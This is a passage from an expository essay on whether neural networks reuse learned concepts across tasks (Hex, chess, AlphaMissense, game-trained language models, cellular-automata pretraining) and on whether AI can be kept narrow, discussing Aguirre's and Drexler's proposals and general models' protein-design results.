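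Misère Hex is a better test of whether concepts transfer. It has the same board and moves as Hex, but a player who connects the two sides loses. A network trained on ordinary 11 by 11 Hex won none of its Misère Hex games at first, as expected of a player pursuing the opposite goal. After 20 hours of training on Misère Hex, it won 98% of its games against a network that had trained only on Misère Hex.

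The team also repeated the second stage after resetting the final layers, which turn activations into moves and evaluations. The Hex network still won 93% of its games, so most of the benefit must have come from earlier layers. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) also notes that the policy and value outputs do not transfer between these two games, although learned features can be useful. Detectors for connected chains are an obvious candidate for such features, since chains matter in both games, but Soemers and colleagues did not look inside the network to check.

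Earlier training could also do lasting harm. A network first trained on 19 by 19 Hex won only 3% of its Misère Hex games after the extra training, and resetting its final layers did not help. It had probably learned little about Hex, because it also lost every game of ordinary Hex on smaller boards without further training. But a network that had learned nothing useful should still have won about 50% of its Misère Hex games after the extra training.

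Many transfers to Hex from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, also ended well below 50%. The team suggests that the two games may define connection too differently, or that the networks had learned to expect ties, which are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex.

The successful networks had trained for 40 hours in total, while their opponents had trained for 20. The win rates therefore show that earlier training on another game can help, but not that it helps more than spending all 40 hours on the new game.

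*Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) comes closer to that comparison. It trained a network on 5 by 5 chess, which reached a rating of 807 on the full board before any training on it. Further training on the full board raised the rating to 1876, about the same as that of a network half its size that had used roughly the same computing time. Knowledge from the small board gave the network a head start, but there is no clear sign that it saved computing time overall.

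### From protein structures to harmful mutations

AlphaFold is a stronger example of transfer to a new kind of question. Missense variants are mutations that replace one amino acid in a protein. Some cause disease, but most have unknown effects. *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023) presents a version of AlphaFold that predicts how likely each variant is to be harmful.

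AlphaFold could not answer this question without further training. According to *GTExome*, an earlier analysis tested AlphaFold on three proteins whose structure a single mutation disrupts, and it failed to predict the disruption in any of them. Similarly, it predicted a nearly unchanged shape for the shortened myoglobin. To make AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind therefore trained the network further on how often variants occur in humans and other primates. A variant that many healthy individuals carry is unlikely to be very harmful, so these frequencies serve as rough labels of harmfulness without any doctor's diagnosis.

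AlphaMissense classifies 32% of all possible human missense variants as probably harmful and 57% as probably harmless, at a cutoff chosen to give 90% precision on a database of known variants. In *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact*, Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023) independently compared it with 38 other predictors and found that its scores agreed better with laboratory measurements than those of earlier methods.

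AlphaMissense can still do badly on a particular gene. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* tested 37 variants of the gene IRF6 in zebrafish. AlphaMissense identified all 19 harmful variants but also classified 15 of the 18 harmless ones as harmful.

Another project used only AlphaFold's predicted structures, not the network itself. *Predicting the pathogenicity of missense variants using features derived from AlphaFold2* measured properties such as how exposed each amino acid is, then trained a new classifier on them. By itself, the classifier was less accurate than existing tools, but adding its score to theirs improved their predictions. AlphaFold's structures therefore contain information that the older tools had missed.

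Reused concepts could plausibly explain this result, because whether a residue is buried or touches a binding site matters for both folding and the effects of a mutation. But beating 38 other predictors doesn't show how much learning to fold proteins helped. Measuring that would require comparing the same network, trained on the same variants, with and without its earlier training on structures. The two tasks are also fairly similar, since both start with a protein sequence and depend on much of the same biology.

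### Games as training for language models

The reported gains furthest from the training task come from language models, which are not specialists to begin with. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, on two games. In Snake, it chose the best and worst next moves on a 10 by 10 board. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and decided whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward for correct answers.

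| Test | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about 3D scenes | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| University subjects | 45.7% | 47.7% |

The gains depended on correct rewards in the game. A model rewarded according to random answers in Snake averaged 49.4% over the first three tests, barely above its 49.1% before training, while correct rewards raised the average to 62.3%. The training method also mattered, since training the model to copy answers from the same game lowered its mathematics score to 38.0%.

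But the prompts included reasoning hints written by another language model, GPT-4o. One hint was to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Without the hints, training on Snake still raised the score for 3D scenes to 80.4%, but the mathematics score was only 48.0%, almost the same as before training. The small gain in mathematics with the hints may therefore come more from practice with mathematical hints than from the game.

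Training on mathematics problems instead of games also produced much of the gain on 3D scenes. MM-Eureka, which started from the same model and was trained this way, reached 79.3% on that test. Xie and colleagues also report that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points in geometry, but this lead comes from one of two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored only 3.8%. The original model had scored 45.6% on that test, so MM-Eureka's low score probably has a cause other than weak geometry. On the other test, MM-Eureka was slightly ahead.

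The model seems to have gained something specific from each game. Training on Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, while training on Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. The model may have learned new spatial skills, or the games may have given it practice in skills it already had.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play simple text games against themselves. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SPIRAL's three games (noughts and crosses, a small version of poker, and a negotiation game) in a more controlled comparison, and had a language model write 26 new games. Before any self-play, the smaller models learned to copy the written reasoning of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as it played. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, none of which involves playing these games.

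| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 43.1% |
| Copying play in SPIRAL's games | 60.6% | 42.7% |
| Copying play in the larger set of games | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Copying solutions to non-game problems | 60.8% | 53.7% |
| Copying moves in the larger set, without the reasoning | 28.8% | 8.4% |
| Copying play in the larger set, then self-play | 64.9% | 48.8% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, copying accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for only 2.4. Training on non-game problems helped almost as much as training on games, while training on moves without reasoning did great harm. The model probably benefited most from learning how a larger model reasons, which the larger model had not learned from these games. About 1,000 recorded games produced nearly all the gain from copying, which is also easier to explain if the training mostly drew on abilities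 the model already had.

The choice of games still made some difference. With the amount of training fixed, the average rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23. The larger set also raised mathematics scores to 45.7%, compared with 40.6% for the non-game problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. The GameSmith paper notes that many of its new games involve arithmetic in their scoring. However, SPIRAL's games produced no gain in Mistral-Nemo, so the benefit also depends on the model.

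### Cellular automata before language

Researchers can avoid the problem of existing abilities by training on artificial data first and on text afterwards. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step by the same rule, based only on each cell's neighbours. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used small random neural networks as the rules and trained language models to predict how the grids would develop, then trained the models on ordinary text. The first stage improved their text predictions by up to 6% and made training up to 1.6 times faster.

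Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of these results in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability, and found that training on automata improved it by 5.4%. They then changed the size of the random numbers that initially represent words. This improved the model that wasn't trained on automata by 9.0%, and training on automata no longer gave an advantage.

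That is good evidence that training on the automata mainly gave the model better starting weights in this experiment. If the model had learned concepts about rules and change that it later used for language, the advantage should have survived a better choice of random weights.

When text was very scarce, at 50 million or 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), training first on automata or on sequences of matching brackets still helped, even with good starting weights. The benefit was gone by one billion tokens. This training was also added to the models' training on text, so it used extra computing power. When Stern and colleagues held total computing power fixed, artificial data never improved the prediction of text, even when the alternative was to repeat the same 100 million tokens.

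The models also began to forget the artificial task as soon as training on text began. Mixing in a little artificial data throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve their predictions of text. The forgetting makes it harder to argue that the models kept reusing what they had learned from the task, although some useful concepts may have survived.

### Do chess or Othello concepts help outside board games?

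None of these experiments shows that the concepts in a chess or Othello network help with a task outside board games. The language models that played games had already learned from text, and Soemers and colleagues transferred networks only between board games. Even within Othello, the inductive bias probe gave little evidence that a transformer relied on the full board when it learned new tasks.

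A chess network accepts only chess positions, so giving it another task would require keeping its middle layers and replacing its input and output layers, as Stern and colleagues did when they moved their models from automata to text. Researchers could then compare it with a network that starts from well-chosen random weights and with one trained on chess positions whose squares had been scrambled. If the real chess network learned the new task faster than both, and removing the directions for particular chess concepts eliminated that advantage, the best explanation would be that the network was reusing those concepts.

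## Could AI be kept strong in one field and weak in others?

Some AI systems are already strong in only one field. Chess engines, for example, play far better than any person and can do nothing else. Nobody has yet shown that the same is possible for open-ended work such as scientific research. This matters for policy because some proposals would have society rely on AI that is powerful only in certain fields and avoid building systems that are powerful at everything. If the best system for medical research also has to know a great deal about everything else, society would give up more under those proposals than their supporters expect.

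### What "narrow" means

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines narrow AI as AI that is trained for one task or a small set of tasks, needs retraining for any new one, and can do little else. Its examples include chess programs and AlphaFold. Aguirre also compares narrow AI with ordinary software, noting that anyone can predict that a top chess program will only play chess, even though nobody can reliably predict its next move.

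Aguirre wants companies to build Tool AI, a broader category than AI that is strong in only one field. In his view, the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A tool can have one of these properties, or two with great care, as long as people keep control of it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes limiting an AI system's task rather than its knowledge. The main example is a translation system, which receives a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. Deep knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology could improve the translation, and Drexler sees no reason to withhold it, because training for quality and efficiency should direct all of it to translating. General ability would come from a large collection of such services, including ones that develop new services, rather than from a single agent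 with its own goals.

| Term | What is limited | Can it know a lot about other fields? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI (Aguirre) | The range of tasks it can do | No |
| Tool AI (Aguirre) | Autonomy, generality or intelligence, under human control | Yes |
| AI service (Drexler) | The task it performs | Yes |

So only Aguirre's narrow AI is weak outside its field, and even that category's boundary is unclear. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being given the rules, as general-purpose AI. But DeepMind trained a separate MuZero network for each game, so each network is narrow by Aguirre's definition, even though the training method is general. Drexler likewise notes that a general learning algorithm makes it possible to learn any particular skill but doesn't supply the skill.

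### The case for relying on limited systems

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, argues that people could get nearly everything they want from AI without general superhuman systems. Many of the most capable programs, such as those for scientific prediction, speech and games, are fairly narrow and use much less computing power than the largest general models. Researchers already have the broad knowledge that these programs lack. Physicists, for example, need better tools more than they need an artificial physicist.

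People could handle wider jobs by connecting several AI components with ordinary software and monitoring what passes between them. No component would come close to general superhuman ability, although the whole might be very general and very capable. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive this way, and calls this a real drawback, but thinks the delay is justified. People can still get any real benefits of more general systems later, whereas a disaster might be irreversible.

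Two of the proposed rules directly concern narrowness. One would cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. The other would impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine all three dangerous properties, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Systems that lack at least one of these properties would face only ordinary liability. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, so it would keep its current regulation.

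The cap restricts how powerful a system is more than how broad it is, since even a small language model is general. It may also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, after five years a system under a fixed cap could match one that today needs about 100 times the computing power the cap allows (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). Aguirre acknowledges that the cap would not stay useful for long in that case. The proposal would then rely mostly on the liability rule, and courts would have to decide how general a system is, which the MuZero example suggests won't be easy.

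### Why broad training may win

Developers may have to train a system broadly even when they want only one skill from it. In Michaud's artificial tasks, networks learned a hard skill only alongside simpler ones, which shows that this can happen, though not how often it does in practice. Broad training may also be cheaper, because developers can train one model and reuse it many times.

Drexler's own example gives this some support. Google trained one translation network on 12 language pairs, with no more parameters than it used for a single pair, and the results came reasonably close to those of the best single-pair networks. Sentences with the same meaning also produced similar activations in different languages, so the network seems to have shared much of what it learned across languages. But all of this sharing was within translation, so it doesn't show that a translation network needs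 to know chemistry.

Protein design models are also becoming more general. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025), a single model does work that used to require several specialised ones, and it matched or outperformed earlier tools on a wide range of design tasks. It is still narrow in Aguirre's sense because it only designs molecules. *AMix-2* (2026) goes further by combining protein sequences and ordinary language in one model that can both answer questions about proteins and design them.

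OpenAI's earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, is harder to classify because it is a specialist built from a general model. OpenAI started with a small version of GPT-4o, to make use of what that model had already learned, and then trained it mostly on protein sequences. OpenAI found that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do.

Drexler wrote before companies began to build many different services on one broadly trained model, and this change affects the safety argument more than the economic one. Drexler expected that optimising a system for translation would concentrate its resources on translation. A shared model has not been optimised for one job in this way and can still do all the others, so a service built on it stays narrow only while the company's limits on the model hold.

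### Can general models already replace protein specialists?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. To design a protein that would attach to the immune receptor IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two molecules might fit together, then wrote and ran a program to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit. Based on the models' written reasoning and code, OpenAI thinks they draw on mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as biology. If so, broad knowledge should help with this kind of work.

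The company Onava made and tested the proteins. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to bind five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their target. Every target had at least one successful design, but the successes were unevenly spread. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), a Japanese news report, 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

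In the second experiment, which was about sequences, the models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound the target. They also redesigned parts of five antibody drugs, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) could still bind. These rates are much higher, but the models were modifying proteins whose general form was already known, which is probably easier than inventing a binder.

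OpenAI also compared its models with specialists in computer tests.

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Build a protein with a requested overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Place a small molecule on a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

On the first of these tasks, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, so only the unreleased model beat it. RFdiffusion has also had two successors, and UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced in October of that year another open-source model that surpasses its predecessors on difficult design problems. OpenAI notes that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. The models are also weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for.

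Laboratory results still seem to favour specialists. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares OpenAI's 10.9% with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. Biohub reports between 36% and 88%, depending on the target, for small binders designed with its specialist ESMFold2. These are not controlled comparisons, because the teams chose different targets and some targets are much harder than others. Biohub's five targets and OpenAI's five have only PD-L1 in common. A proper comparison would require one laboratory to test the same number of designs from each system on the same targets.

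Anthropic had its general model Claude run open-source protein models and manage the whole design process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude's best design for one target beat the winning entry from a human competition. For maltose-binding protein, which has an unusually smooth surface, none of its 90 designs was confirmed to bind. On another target, TNFα, a less capable Claude model succeeded where a stronger one failed, and Anthropic was not sure why. So a model with greater general ability is not reliably better at every specialist problem.

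General models have quickly become useful protein designers, which is evidence that designing proteins doesn't require a system trained only on proteins. But they depended on specialist models in both laboratory projects, so these results don't show that the specialists are obsolete.

### What do chess engines and AlphaFold prove?

An AI can be extremely strong in one field without general ability. AlphaZero's chess network, which trained only on chess, is a clear example, and one example is enough to disprove the claim that superhuman performance always requires general intelligence.

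The proof is narrower than it may seem, because few jobs outside games suit training as well as chess does. The rules of chess are complete, the board shows nearly everything that matters, and the result of a finished game is always clear. A program can easily play millions of practice games, and a designer can write the whole goal into the training formula.

AlphaFold is the more important example for policy because it solved a problem in natural science with practical uses. But it too had a precise task. Biologists had already measured many protein structures, so a program could learn from known answers, and anyone could score its predictions against new measurements. People also chose the question, since AlphaFold does not decide which proteins are worth studying or detect when a surprising result came from a contaminated sample. It could not predict which mutations were harmful until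 Google DeepMind trained it further. That limit made it less useful, but it is encouraging for anyone who hopes that narrow systems stay narrow.

Research as a whole has no such boundary. A drug development project may begin with genetics, depend on chemistry, and fail because of a statistical mistake, and nobody can list in advance what knowledge it will need. Success in chess and protein folding is little evidence of whether a system trained only on biology could carry out such a project. GPT-6's results don't settle the question either, because they come from well-defined design problems that specialists can also solve.

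### Can people and specialists supply the breadth together?

Supporters of limited systems can reply that no single program has to do research from start to finish. Drexler argues that specialised services can be combined to provide complex ones, with some services coordinating the others. In OpenAI's first experiment, which worked roughly this way, one model proposed shapes, others wrote sequences and selected candidates, and a laboratory checked the results. Scientists could divide much of their work in the same way and keep the most open-ended decisions for themselves.

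But breadth is most useful in coordination, because whoever decides which tool to use, and whether to believe its answer, needs to understand several fields. Masters and colleagues' experiments show that a co-folding model may confidently leave a ligand in a binding site that no longer exists. It takes someone who knows chemistry to see the mistake. People can do the coordinating, but only at human speed. A competitor who lets a general model do it may move faster, though the system is then no longer narrow. This competitive pressure is presumably why Aguirre wants international agreements and not just voluntary restraint.

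Drexler would answer that a coordinator can also have a bounded task, however much it knows. This may be right, and it is the strongest argument on that side because it doesn't depend on keeping systems ignorant. But Drexler doesn't settle how many tasks are bounded in the way translation is. Planning a research programme takes longer than translating a page and has no obvious end, so it is a much harder case for his argument.

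Specialised tools also make general systems stronger. A general model that can run programs can play chess like Stockfish by running Stockfish, without learning the game itself. The same applies to more dangerous fields. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at carrying out protein-design workflows. Keeping specialist systems narrow therefore does little to limit what a general model can do with them. A narrow system isn't necessarily safe by itself either. Aguirre compares tools in general to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger. For example, a program that only designs proteins could help someone design a harmful one.
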